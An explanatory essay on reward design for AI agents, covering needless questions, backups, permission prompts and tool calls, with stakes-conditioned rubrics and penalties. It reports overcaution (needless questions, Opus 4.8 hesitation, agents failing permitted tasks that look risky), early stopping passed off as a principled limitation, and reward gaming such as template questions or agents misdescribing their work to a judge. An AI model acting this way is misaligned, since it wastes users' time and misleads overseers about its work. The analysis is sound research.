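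Researchers rewarded correct answers and gave extra credit for questions whose replies made the correct answer more likely. They also added a bonus that rewarded asking about ambiguous queries and penalized asking about clear ones. With the bonus, a model with 7 billion parameters asked clarifying questions on 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones. Without it, the rates were 17.1% and 3.6%.

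The model was clearly selective, but only 16% of the queries in the dataset were ambiguous. In 1,000 queries with that mix, it would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. So about three in five of its questions would be about clear queries, despite the penalty. Similarly, if most of an agent's work is routine and it asks needless questions on even a modest share of those tasks, they can outnumber its useful questions on other tasks.

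The full reward still produced the most accurate answers, and the simulated user's time had no value in the experiment. Removing the bonus eliminated both the credit for useful questions and the penalty for needless ones, so the comparison can't show how often a model would ask if it received only the credit. Li and colleagues also ran each version only once.

A model can ask too often even if nobody has rewarded it for asking. Li and colleagues gave an untrained version of their model a prompt that let it choose between asking and answering. It asked for clarification on 41.0% of clear queries and 32.9% of ambiguous ones. The trained model asked less often, on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two general-knowledge sets it had never seen.

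A question can also be poor because it ignores the details of the task. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask about incomplete bug reports before a coding agent began the repair. Their reward favoured questions that were specific to the report, not already answered in it, answerable by a user and likely to help the agent.

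Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that without a reward for specific questions, the model learned to reuse template questions, such as broad requests for version numbers and generic requests for steps to reproduce the bug. These questions scored well on many bug reports, whatever the reports contained, much as a medical model can attach the same disclaimer to any answer. They describe this failure but don't measure how often it occurred.

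With the full reward, the model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, and the agent repaired 36.8% of the bugs. When GPT-5 asked the questions, it averaged 5.1 per report, and the agent repaired 35.6%. The agent repaired only 22.4% without any questions, so asking helped, but GPT-5's roughly two extra questions per report brought no visible benefit.

The content of the model's questions mattered more than their number. When trained without the reward for answerable questions, the model still asked 2.5 questions per report, but the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs. A rubric item that gave credit for "asked the user for missing details" would not distinguish this model from the much more useful version trained with that reward. Every report in the test was missing information, so the study doesn't show how often either model would question a user whose report was complete.

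### Hesitation in a released model

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) lists "excessive hesitation and early stopping" among the themes in feedback from people who tried the model before its release. According to this feedback, the model often paused to ask unnecessary follow-up questions and sometimes told users to go to bed. People also reported that it deleted files when the need to do so was debatable, so the same model can be both too cautious and not cautious enough.

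None of this feedback was entirely new, which suggests that earlier Claude models had drawn similar complaints. Anthropic doesn't report how many users complained, and it notes that some of the feedback didn't match its own measurements. It also doesn't trace the hesitation to rubric rewards or any other part of the training.

Some of the early stopping may have been a way to save work rather than a precaution. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. According to its report, staff had paid much attention to a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation, and evidence from inside the model suggested awareness of the shortcut. Scoring precautions more carefully wouldn't necessarily prevent this behavior.

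Anthropic tests for excessive caution. It trains Claude on a constitution, a document that describes the values and behaviour the company intends, and tests how well models follow it on 15 qualities. One of these is whether a model treats caution as having downsides or as the correct choice by default. An investigator model conducted about 1,000 simulated conversations with each model, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored them from −3 to +3.

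Opus 4.8 scored best of four Claude models, or statistically tied for best, on every quality. That doesn't show it had the right amount of caution, because it was compared only with other Claude models. The score also reflects a general attitude rather than the number of needless questions, so the users' complaints could be accurate despite the good result.

Another test in the card covers the opposite fault. Researchers give the model a computer task that they have made impossible, such as labelling a nonexistent item in a software project. The model should report the problem and wait for instructions, and it fails if it creates a new item to label. Opus 4.8 did better than all earlier Claude models, but a model that stopped to ask on every task would also do well. Running the original, possible versions alongside the impossible ones would show whether a model stops when it should continue.

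The company has since released several newer models, so these complaints may not describe its current ones.

### How extra prompts can reduce safety

Asking users too often wastes time and can also make accidents more likely, because users may stop reading the requests or turn them off.

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports on one week of interactive sessions in the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command). Users approved 97.1% of the requests. In 13.4% of sessions, Kiro was set from the start to run every tool without asking.

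According to Giri and Raina, many users chose that setting after seeing too many prompts. Those users could then no longer approve or refuse even dangerous actions, so the excessive prompting left them less protected.

These prompts came from permission rules in Kiro's software, not from a habit that a model had learned, but they are still evidence of how people respond to frequent requests. The 97.1% approval rate doesn't prove that the requests were needless. It fits equally well with careful users approving actions that were fine and with users approving almost everything without looking.

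A survey suggests that inattentive approval is common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) questioned 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

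Even among developers who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among the others.

Wu and colleagues point out that approving an action without close review can be sensible if the action is familiar and harmless. Some developers may also rely on a different safeguard, since 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't show that frequent requests cause careless approval, which Wu and colleagues leave as a hypothesis for later research. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that fatigue may make additional prompts less effective.

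Of the same developers, 65% did want to be consulted before an agent changed code that was in production, critical or important for security, and 57% wanted it to stop and ask when its instructions were unclear. An agent that also seeks reassurance about minor edits makes these requests harder to notice.

### Whether a rare refusal justifies many prompts

A defender of frequent prompts could argue that one refusal may prevent a disaster large enough to justify thousands of approvals. Kiro's figures allow a rough test of this argument. In 1,000 tool calls, Kiro would ask for approval 158 times, and users would refuse four or five of those requests, or about one in 34.

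Suppose each prompt takes 15 seconds of the user's time. The 158 prompts then take about 40 minutes, so they are worthwhile if the average refusal prevents a loss of more than nine minutes. Saving the shop's live orders table, which would take 3,000 minutes to repair, would make up for the time spent on 12,000 prompts. Kiro would need to make about 76,000 tool calls to produce that many prompts.

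The reply is therefore sound if even a small share of refusals prevent serious damage, but Giri and Raina don't report what users refused. Some requests may have been for dangerous commands, and others for harmless edits that the user preferred to make differently. If the average refusal saved only two minutes, the 158 prompts would save about nine minutes and take up 40 minutes.

Even if the prompts are worthwhile as a group, many of them may not be. Suppose 16 of the 158 concern actions that could do serious damage, and the other 142 concern actions such as listing the files in a folder. All the benefit comes from the 16, while the 142 take up more than half an hour and prevent nothing. An Amazon employee quoted by Giri and Raina received 15 approval requests for similarly basic actions during one quick test.

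The 142 prompts do harm if they make the user less attentive to the 16 important ones. Suppose a user who sees only the important prompts stops 90% of damaging actions, while one who sees all 158 stops 60%. If users also switch off the prompts in 13.4% of sessions, the share of damaging actions stopped falls to about 52%. The attention figures are invented, but they illustrate why a rare, valuable refusal justifies prompts only for the kind of action that was refused.

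To ask users less often, Kiro now offers a language model that can review actions its permission rules don't cover and approve them, block them or refer them to the user. During a week of internal use at Amazon, the rules settled about 70% of actions, and the model referred about 2% of the rest to the user. That is about six referrals per 1,000 actions, compared with 158 prompts per 1,000 tool calls in the earlier data, although the two samples differ and the rules can still produce prompts of their own. Giri and Raina don't report how many harmful actions the model let through, so their figures don't show whether users were any safer.

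## Scoring items that depend on the stakes

Developers can stop rewarding needless backups by using stakes-conditioned items, which give credit for a precaution only when an action puts enough at risk to call for one. Copying the shop's orders before changing them would still earn two points, but copying a scratch file would earn nothing.

### Rewriting the backup item

The item "made a backup before changing data" doesn't specify when an agent should make a backup or what counts as a good one. A conditional version could read as follows.

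| Part of the item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The change overwrites or deletes data that would take more than an hour to recreate, or that other people depend on |
| Adequate precaution | Before the change, the agent makes or finds a current copy of all the affected data, in a place the change can't reach |
| Score when the trigger is present | 2 points with the precaution, 0 without it |
| Score when the trigger is absent | None: the item's points leave both the score and the total |

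The one-hour limit comes from comparing the time a backup takes with the time it saves on average. If a backup takes half a minute and prevents 90% of the loss, and one change in 100 goes wrong, backing up saves time on average once the potential loss exceeds about 56 minutes. Slower backups or safer changes would justify a higher limit.

The wording of the precaution matters too. "Makes or finds" lets an agent rely on a current backup that already exists, and "all the affected data" rules out copying only one of two tables. The copy must also be stored where the change can't affect it, as the accident with Windows junctions showed.

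An item such as "assessed the risk before acting" would be a poor substitute because it would also be a presence item. An agent could satisfy it by writing "risk: low" at the start of every task.

The live orders table meets the trigger because a mistake would take 3,000 minutes to repair and the shop's staff depend on the data. Its backup takes 10 minutes rather than half a minute, and 2% of changes go wrong rather than 1%, so a backup saves more time than it takes, on average, once the possible loss exceeds about 560 minutes. Here the possible loss is more than five times that. On the ten-point rubric, a successful change scores 1.0 with a backup and 0.8 without one. The scratch file doesn't meet the trigger because a mistake wastes one minute and nobody else opens the file. The two backup points therefore don't apply, and a successful rename scores eight out of eight whether or not the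 agent makes a backup.

### Three scores for a needless backup

When the trigger is absent, developers could also credit the backup, as a presence item does, or deduct points for it. The table compares the scores for a successful rename of the scratch file, using a one-point deduction as an example.

| Rule | With a backup | Without a backup | Direct effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit anyway | 10/10 = 1.0 | 8/10 = 0.8 | Backups become more common |
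| Drop the item | 8/8 = 1.0 | 8/8 = 1.0 | None |
| Deduct a point | 7/8 = 0.875 | 8/8 = 1.0 | Backups become less common |

Suppose all eight attempts in a group succeed and half of them include a backup. Under GRPO, the attempts with a backup get an advantage of +1 if the developers still give credit for it, 0 if they drop the item, and −1 if they deduct a point for it.

Dropping the item removes the incentive to back up scratch files, but the agent can still carry the habit over from serious tasks. Suppose training on live tables multiplies the odds of a backup there by 50, and half of that effect, on a logarithmic scale, carries over to scratch files. The odds on scratch files then rise about sevenfold, which takes the backup rate from 5% to 27%. The reward for scratch files doesn't bring the rate back down, because attempts score the same with or without a backup. Reflection's agent similarly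 carried over its habit of asking follow-up questions.

A deduction pushes the rate back down, but it does more damage when the developers misjudge the stakes. If they label the live table as trivial, the agent learns to skip a 10-minute backup that prevents an average loss of 54 minutes, so each skipped backup loses a net 44 minutes on average. If they label a scratch file as serious, the agent wastes about half a minute. With these figures, a deduction does more harm than good if more than about one in 90 of the tasks labelled trivial is really a live table. It is therefore safer to deduct points only when the stakes are clearly low, and to drop the item when they are in doubt.

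### Items that do not apply

A conditional item can turn back into a presence item if the judge can only mark it "met" or "not met". Neither answer fits the scratch file. The judge may mark an attempt without a backup "not met", giving it eight points out of ten, and mark an attempt with a backup "met", giving it all ten. The judge therefore needs a third answer, "does not apply", and the scoring program must then remove the item's points from the total.

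If the judge marks the item as failed in every attempt, all the scores fall by 0.2, which makes no difference under GRPO. Under all-or-nothing scoring, however, every attempt would fail if the backup were a required item, and the agent would learn nothing from the task. The error also makes a model that rightly skips the backup look worse in tests than it is.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents handle unsafe requests, avoids a similar error by trying each kind of attack only in scenarios where it could work. An attack that reuses an expired approval, for example, needs a scenario that involves approvals. Otherwise, agents could have earned credit for resisting impossible attacks.

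### RUBAS

RUBAS, a training method from Tsinghua University and Huawei, changes both the items and their weights to suit the task. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, scored each attempt on four dimensions:

- Tool-use safety: whether the agent used suitable tools, in a safe order.
- Argument safety: whether it gave those tools safe and correct inputs.
- Response safety: whether its final message was safe.
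- Helpfulness: whether it completed a legitimate task.

GPT-5.1 wrote the tasks and then a separate rubric for each one. A program could check nearly all the items, such as whether the agent called a particular tool or kept a payment below a limit. Only the item on whether the agent had refused needed a model judge. The weight of each dimension depended on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Training cases | Tool-use safety | Argument safety | Response safety | Helpfulness |
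|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 118 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Sensitive | 235 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmful | 2,000 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

Benign tasks carry little risk. Sensitive tasks are legitimate too, but a mistake on one could do real harm. If all four dimensions apply, helpfulness makes up two-thirds of the weight on a benign task and 29% on a sensitive one.

A dimension that doesn't apply gets a weight of zero, which also removes it from the total. Each dimension is scored from −1 to 1, so if argument safety were irrelevant to a sensitive task but counted as failed, a perfect attempt would score 0.53 instead of 1.

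Loye and colleagues compared RUBAS with a simpler reward based on fixed rules. Under those rules, the agent earned a point for using any tool on a benign task, using only safe tools on a sensitive task, or refusing a harmful task without using any tools.

Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety tests fell from 52.7% before training to 24.2% with the rules and 15.9% with RUBAS. For Qwen3-14B, the scores were much closer, at 26.4% with the rules and 24.8% with RUBAS. GLM-4.7-Flash lost the ability to call tools properly in all three training runs with the rules. With RUBAS, its risk score fell from 37.1% to 28.2%.

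Both kinds of safety training slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a test of calling functions correctly, from 83.7% before training to 80.8% with the rules and 79.5% with RUBAS.

The simpler reward also treated the three kinds of task differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether that helps. It is better evidence for detailed items than for conditional ones. Loye and colleagues also tried letting a model choose the weights for each task, but fixed weights did about as well or slightly better.

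These results don't show whether RUBAS reduces needless precautions. The safety tests measure whether agents give in to attacks or act unsafely, and the other tests cover function calls and false claims about tools. An agent could back up every file it edits with little effect on any of these scores. The training also gave agents little practice at low-stakes work, since benign tasks made up only 5% of the cases.

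In one example, a user asks a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps to free up space. Models trained by three other methods deleted a camera app and a banking app, while the RUBAS model asked the user which apps to remove. Loye and colleagues credit the RUBAS model with detecting the risk, but it wrote nothing about risk in its reasoning. It wrote only that it had no way to check how much space each app used. The search tool, which the other models had used, would have given it those sizes. Asking before deleting a banking app was sensible, but the model would have asked about a worthless app for the same reason.

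### Rewarding restraint as well as use

In *LocalAgent*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for not using a tool when it didn't need to. The model decides whether two photographs show the same physical object, and it can call a program that compares small regions of the images. An unnecessary comparison resembles an unnecessary backup, though the work isn't about safety.

The researchers tested the untrained model on each training example, with and without the program's results. They labelled an example "no tool" if the model answered correctly without the results, and "use tool" if it answered correctly only with them. They then relabelled some examples of both kinds as "uncertain".

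During training, a valid call to the program earned a reward on "use tool" examples and a small penalty on "no tool" ones. Not calling it had the opposite effect. On "uncertain" examples, a call earned a smaller reward and not calling earned nothing. Guo and colleagues also capped the credit for tool use when the final answer was wrong, so that the model couldn't make up for bad answers with good tool use.

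The trained model called the program on 12.13% of test examples. It averaged 80.7% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the best model trained to reason without the program. The gain could come from the program itself as much as from the labels, but the low call rate shows that a model can learn to use a checking tool sparingly while its accuracy improves.

These labels record only whether the tool changes the answer. For a backup, developers would also need to know how much could be lost if something went wrong. They can't find out whether a backup is worthwhile by running the task without one, because accidents are rare. If one change in 1,000 goes wrong, 100 trial runs will show no accident about 90% of the time. It would be better to make the mistake deliberately in a disposable copy and measure how long the repair takes.

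### Matched tasks that differ only in the stakes

Even with correct labels, an agent may learn the wrong cue. If all the serious tasks are long database jobs and all the trivial ones are short file edits, the agent can earn full marks by making a backup only when the job is long. It would then skip the backup before running a short command that wipes a customer table.

Matched tasks keep the instruction from revealing the stakes. The agent gets the same instruction to change a table of orders, once with real orders and once with invented ones, and can find out which it has by checking the database settings. Table names shouldn't reveal this either, so some live tables should have dull names and some practice tables alarming ones.

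Matched tasks won't teach the agent to check whether a table is live unless a needless backup lowers its score. With a one-point deduction, an agent that always makes a backup scores 1.0 on the live table and 0.875 on the practice table. An agent that never makes one scores 0.8 and 1.0, while one that checks first can score 1.0 on both. If the developers instead leave the backup item out of the practice table's score, an agent that always makes a backup also scores 1.0 on both and has no reason to check.

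Two benchmarks from September 2026 come close to this design, but they vary whether an action is allowed rather than how much it puts at risk. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) has four versions of each of 1,000 tasks. The versions share tools and a workflow but differ in whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. The agent doesn't see the labels for risk and permission.

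Most agents were too cautious when a permitted task looked dangerous. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine but were forbidden, yet it completed only 28.7% of those that looked risky but were allowed. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed avoided unsafe actions in only 66.4% of the forbidden tasks but completed 90.2% of the allowed ones. Some of the permitted versions use a sandbox or invented records, which lowers the stakes too, but the main results don't separate these from the other permitted versions.

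Yang and colleagues also used matched tasks, separate from the test tasks, to train a second model that revises an agent's reasoning just before the agent acts. Its training examples included unsafe plans to correct, needless refusals to correct and sound reasoning to leave alone. With this helper, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the permitted tasks that looked risky and still avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine. An untrained helper raised completion to 46.7% but lowered the rate of avoiding unsafe actions to 87.6%.

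Across ten agents, the trained helper raised completion by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on the forbidden tasks by 5.4. But GPT-5.5's safety across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The experiment suggests that training on both kinds of error can reduce both, but it used written corrections rather than rewards and left the agents unchanged.

BLINDSPOT pairs some of its attacks with a "safe twin". In one example, a finance analyst asks an agent to send a confidential report to somebody outside the company without the required approval. In the twin, the recipient is a colleague who is allowed to see it. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the forbidden action in 4% of attacks but completed only 74% of the safe twins.

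Llama-3.3-70B did better on the twins, with 7% and 98%, but Asif and colleagues also report that it needlessly refused 9% of them. Each run can have only one outcome, so the two shares shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Small differences in these results therefore deserve little weight.

An agent could do well on both benchmarks and still run checks out of habit. It might complete every permitted task after making three pointless backups, and neither benchmark would count them.

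### Who sets the stakes label

Scoring a conditional item well requires judging the stakes correctly. Loye and colleagues tested how well models write rubrics by having people revise GPT-5.1's rubrics for 200 tasks. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores from the original and revised rubrics differed by an average of 0.07 on harmful tasks, 0.14 on benign ones and 0.19 on sensitive ones. Rubrics by two other models also differed most from the revised ones on sensitive tasks. Sensitive tasks are legitimate ones where mistakes matter, so they are where an agent most needs to judge which precautions are worthwhile.

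In training, developers can often avoid relying on a model's opinion. The builder of the practice environment knows whether a table holds real orders and whether another copy exists, and a program can record both facts before the agent starts. BLINDSPOT includes a procedure that could help decide which precaution is adequate. The procedure returns to a saved point in an attempt, compares interventions such as asking for approval or blocking the action, and picks the least burdensome one that prevents the harm.

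This works less well for tasks taken from real use, where a file's value may be unknown. Developers can drop the item in those cases. The agent then gets less practice at judging real files, but it doesn't learn from a guess about what they're worth.

The label can also be true but unfair to the agent. If a folder holds the only copy of a thesis and nothing the agent can open reveals this, punishing the agent for skipping the backup teaches it to back up everything. Liu and colleagues sort the reasons for holding back by whether an agent could first notice them in the request, in the list of available tools, or only in what a tool returns. Developers could likewise record when an agent could first notice the stakes, and apply the trigger only if it could have found the evidence before it acted.

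An agent that could have looked at the evidence but didn't has no such excuse. Agents can also fail after seeing the evidence. This accounted for 74% of the failures that Liu and colleagues recorded in cases where the reason to stop emerged only during the work.

### Hindsight and misleading descriptions

When a judge reads the whole record, the outcome may influence its score. It may rate a sensible backup as pointless because nothing went wrong, or rate skipping the backup as reckless because the data was lost, even when the risk was tiny. Asif and colleagues judge each action by the rules and circumstances in force when the agent took it. Developers could do the same for stakes by cutting off the record just before the change and having the judge score whether a precaution was worthwhile at that point.

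A shortened record still contains the agent's own account of its work, and a conditional item gives the agent a reason to distort that account. Suppose an agent changes the live orders table without a backup and describes the work as "a minor cleanup". If the judge believes this and drops the item, the score rises from 0.8 to 1.0. An agent that backs up a scratch file can raise its score by calling the file critical.

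Fixing the label before the attempt removes this incentive. If a judge has to set the label afterwards, it should see the commands and the state of the files but not the agent's comments. BLINDSPOT similarly gives more weight to what an agent did than to what it said, so a cautious message doesn't excuse an agent that shared a restricted file.

### Cases near the threshold

With a one-hour limit, an agent must back up data that would take 61 minutes to recreate but needn't back up data that would take 59. No agent can estimate these times that precisely, so its score near the limit would depend partly on luck.

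Mistakes near the limit matter little if the limit is in the right place. At 59 minutes, a half-minute backup saves an average of 0.53 minutes, so making it is worth almost the same as skipping it. Developers can also leave a gap between the two rules, for example by giving credit above three hours, deducting points below ten minutes and dropping the item in between. This resembles the "uncertain" label in LocalAgent, except that Guo and colleagues gave some credit for using the tool in uncertain cases.

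A threshold also encourages an agent to split a large job into small ones. If each record takes only a minute to recreate, deleting 500 records in a single command might meet the trigger, but deleting them one at a time might never meet it. The judge or scoring program should therefore add up everything the agent changes during an attempt and apply the trigger to the total. Here the total is 500 minutes of work, so the agent should make one backup before the first deletion.

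## Penalties for unnecessary steps

Developers can use conditional rubric items to control when a precaution earns credit, and they can also penalize the agent for taking steps. The penalty can be flat, applying to every step, or selective, applying only to steps that a rule or a judge flags as unnecessary.

### Charging for every step

Suppose the reward subtracts each minute the agent spends and each minute of work lost to its mistakes, but gives no credit for taking precautions. The agent then gains from a precaution exactly when it is worth taking. The table applies this to the scratch file and the live table, with all figures in minutes.

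| Precaution | Charge | Average saving | Change in score if the reward counts losses | Change in score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backing up the scratch file | 0.5 | 0.009 | −0.491 | −0.5 |
| Backing up the live table | 10 | 54 | +44 | −10 |
| Making a second backup of the live table | 10 | 5.4 | −4.6 | −10 |

If the reward counts losses, the agent scores best by making the first backup of the live table and skipping the other two backups, which is the right choice in all three cases. Nobody has to label the table as live. But the penalty for each step must match the time it takes, because if the penalty for the second backup is too small, the agent still gains by making it. The presence item must also be removed, since its credit can exceed even the full penalty for backing up the scratch file.

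In the last column, disasters never occur in training, so every backup lowers the score and the agent learns to skip backing up both the live table and the scratch file. Backing up the live table lowers the score 20 times as much because it takes longer.

Rare accidents can have the same effect even if the reward counts them in full. Suppose an agent changes the live table eight times and makes a backup in four of the attempts. In about 92% of such groups, none of the four unprotected attempts causes an accident, and GRPO gives the attempts with a backup an advantage of −1. In nearly all the other groups, one unprotected attempt loses 3,000 minutes. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which this loss widens, so the average advantage of a backup in these groups is only about +0.37. The average over all groups is about −0.9, so the agent learns to skip a backup that saves a net 44 minutes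 on average. (This leaves out mistakes made after a backup, which would lower the figure further.) Methods that subtract the group's average without dividing by the spread don't have this problem, but they still need enough attempts for accidents to appear.

Developers could instead subtract the expected loss of 54 minutes whenever an agent changes a live table without a backup, whether or not anything goes wrong. Making the backup would then score higher in every group. However, developers would have to know which tables are live, and a flat penalty was attractive because it didn't require that.

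### Penalizing only needless steps

A program can recognize some needless steps without a judge. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang and colleagues reduce their coding agent's reward when it runs the same command a third time in a row, repeats a command when nothing has changed since the last run, runs a script that only prints fixed text, or runs a command that does nothing, such as a pause. These rules can only lower the reward, so the agent can't earn points by gaming them. They work well against redundant checks but wouldn't penalize the first backup of a scratch file, because that step has an effect and isn't a repeat.

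Catching such a step requires judging whether the task called for it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small model, GPT-5 Nano, to make this judgment. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which a web search helps to answer, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for a Python program. In some runs, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a label from a web index, and the agent learned to search when it saw the tag. It searched on 40.1% of grade-school mathematics problems with the tag and 0.9% without it.

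The researchers then subtracted 0.5 points for each tool call that the judge considered unnecessary, while a correct answer still earned 1 point. Searches fell to 0.2% with or without the tag, and accuracy on the tagged problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. On harder mathematics problems with the tag, searches fell from 22.6% to zero, and accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.2%.

This is good evidence that a selective penalty can remove a habit triggered by a superficial cue. An agent that backs up anything with "production" in its name would have a similar habit. But a web search is almost never useful for these problems, so the judge's task was easy, and the figures don't show how many useful searches a penalty would suppress on other kinds of problems.

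*ToolVision* (2026), which concerns a model that uses image tools, measures whether tools help instead of relying on a judge's opinion. It compared attempts with and without tools before reinforcement learning, then gave extra reward for successful tool use only on questions where tools had helped. Like the labels in LocalAgent, such trials would miss most of the benefit of a backup.

Another approach is to penalize only the steps that exceed a budget. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a task that needs four tool calls has a budget of six. Removing this penalty lowered the average score across three benchmarks by about nine points, so the penalty improved results as well as saving effort. But the budget grows with a task's complexity, which is a poor guide to its stakes. At the same ratio, a task that needs 40 calls would have 20 to spare for pointless checks, while deleting a customer table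 with one command would have a budget of 1.5, so the agent would be penalized for making a backup first.

### How often the judge can be wrong

Suppose the reward gives w points for a needed check, subtracts v points for a needless one, and does nothing if the agent makes no check. The judge sometimes mistakes one kind for the other. If it wrongly penalizes a share e of needed checks, a needed check earns on average

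(1 − e) × w − e × v

which is positive as long as e is less than w/(w + v). If the judge wrongly credits a share f of needless checks, a needless check earns

f × w − (1 − f) × v

which is negative as long as f is less than v/(w + v). With w = 1 and v = 3, needed checks survive if the judge wrongly penalizes fewer than 25% of them, and the reward discourages needless checks if the judge wrongly credits fewer than 75%.

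| Penalty v, with w = 1 | Needed checks survive if wrongly penalized less often than | Needless checks decline if wrongly credited less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |

The two limits always add up to 100%, so developers can raise the tolerance for one kind of error only by lowering it for the other. A large penalty suits a judge that is too generous, as the judges were in Mahmoud and colleagues' study of written answers. A judge deciding whether a backup was necessary may instead be too strict, especially with hindsight.

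Once a needed check loses points on average, the agent learns to skip all needed checks, not just the share the judge wrongly penalizes. For example, if the judge wrongly penalizes 30% of needed checks and v is 3, a needed check earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points on average. The overall error rate can hide this problem, because a judge that is wrong about 10% of all needed checks might be wrong about 60% of those on tables with dull names. The agent would then learn to leave those tables unprotected.

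These limits assume that a check affects the score only through the judge. In the experiment with web searches, w was zero, so the first limit would also have been zero, but a useful search could still raise the score by improving the answer. A search that raised the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points would add 0.3 points on average. A penalty of 0.5 would outweigh that gain only if the judge wrongly penalized the search more than 60% of the time. If data is never lost in training, a backup brings no such gain, so even a few wrong penalties would teach the agent to skip it. A penalty with no matching credit is therefore much safer for searches and tests, whose benefits show up in the result, than for precautions against rare accidents.

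### The price of a needless question

A reward can also include a penalty for asking the user questions. In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a household robot in simulation to help the same people over several days. The robot saw only part of what a person was doing, and it could ask about their goal or needs before helping. In ASK-RL, the main version that learned from rewards, each decision earned one of four scores, where c is the penalty for asking a question.

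| | The robot needed to ask | The robot didn't need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| It asks | 1 − c | −c |
| It acts without asking | −1 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the robot needs to ask. Asking earns q × (1 − c) − (1 − q) × c on average, which simplifies to q − c. Acting earns (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. Asking is therefore better when

q > (1 + c)/3

He and colleagues don't give a value for c. If c were 0.2, the robot should ask when the chance that it needs to ask is above 0.4.

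That threshold is high for such a small c, mainly because a needless question forfeits the point for acting correctly. Even if c were zero, the robot should ask only when q exceeded one-third. At c = 0.2, a needless question leaves the robot 1.2 points worse off than acting, although He and colleagues describe the penalty as mild. In practice, the robot could ask, hear that it was right and then help just as well. If the table gave 1 − c in that case, asking would be better than acting whenever q was above c/2, or 0.1.

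The table also treats all mistakes alike. An extension that isn't in the paper is to replace the loss of 1 point for a missed question with a loss of L. Acting without asking then earns (1 − q) − q × L, and asking is better when

q > (1 + c)/(2 + L)

With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 when L is 1, as before. It falls to 0.1 when L is 10 and to about 0.012 when L is 100. It rises to 0.57 when L is 0.1, so if a mistake hardly matters, the agent should ask only if it is more likely than not to need the answer. The penalty for a question is the same in every case, but the agent asks readily about the orders table and rarely about the scratch file. Training can produce this behaviour only if L varies between tasks.

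A second version of the robot, ASK-L2D, comes closer to this. It asks when its estimated probability of needing to ask exceeds the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for a mistake. With penalties of 0.2 and 10, that threshold would be 2%. But the formula uses the same penalty for a mistake on every task, so it doesn't adapt to the stakes either.

Both versions helped more accurately than a robot that never asked. They also asked less often than a robot that only had a prompt with two worked examples, which asked the most. They tended to ask a lot in the first days and less once they had a record of the person's habits. Every robot also had a daily limit on questions, so the scores weren't the only restraint. He and colleagues didn't test how the results change with c.

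### Telling the model the price

With a fixed c, the penalty for asking is the same in every situation, although the same person may welcome a question on a quiet morning and resent it during a meeting. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the penalty in the prompt instead. Their model answered questions that were sometimes ambiguous. For example, a question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has won could refer to the men's or the women's team. The model could guess, answer several versions of the question, or ask which one the user meant.

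The reward was the accuracy of the final answer, scored from 0 to 100, minus penalties for asking questions and for each word of the answer. The penalty for a question was 0, 2 or 20 points, depending on the training conversation, and the model could see it. The model should therefore ask only if it expects the reply to improve its accuracy by more than the penalty. The table compares how often the trained model asked with how often two stronger models did, given the same information but without this training.

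| Model | Question is free | Question costs 2 | Question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions more often as the penalty for asking rose, so stating a penalty doesn't ensure that a model will act on it. The trained model responded sensibly even to penalties it had not seen in training.

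The trained model asked less and answered more accurately than the same model before training. On ambiguous questions, the share of conversations in which it asked fell from 66.8% to 40.3%, while accuracy rose from 16.2 to 19.9. On clear questions, asking fell from 64.8% to 26.5%, and accuracy rose from 33.1 to 41.3. These averages include conversations with no penalty for asking. On a second set of questions, about financial documents, the untrained model had asked too little, and training raised asking on ambiguous questions from 18.0% to 42.9% and accuracy from 55.3 to 65.7. Training with a penalty on questions can correct an agent that asks too rarely as well as one that asks too often, provided the reward also counts the value of the answers.

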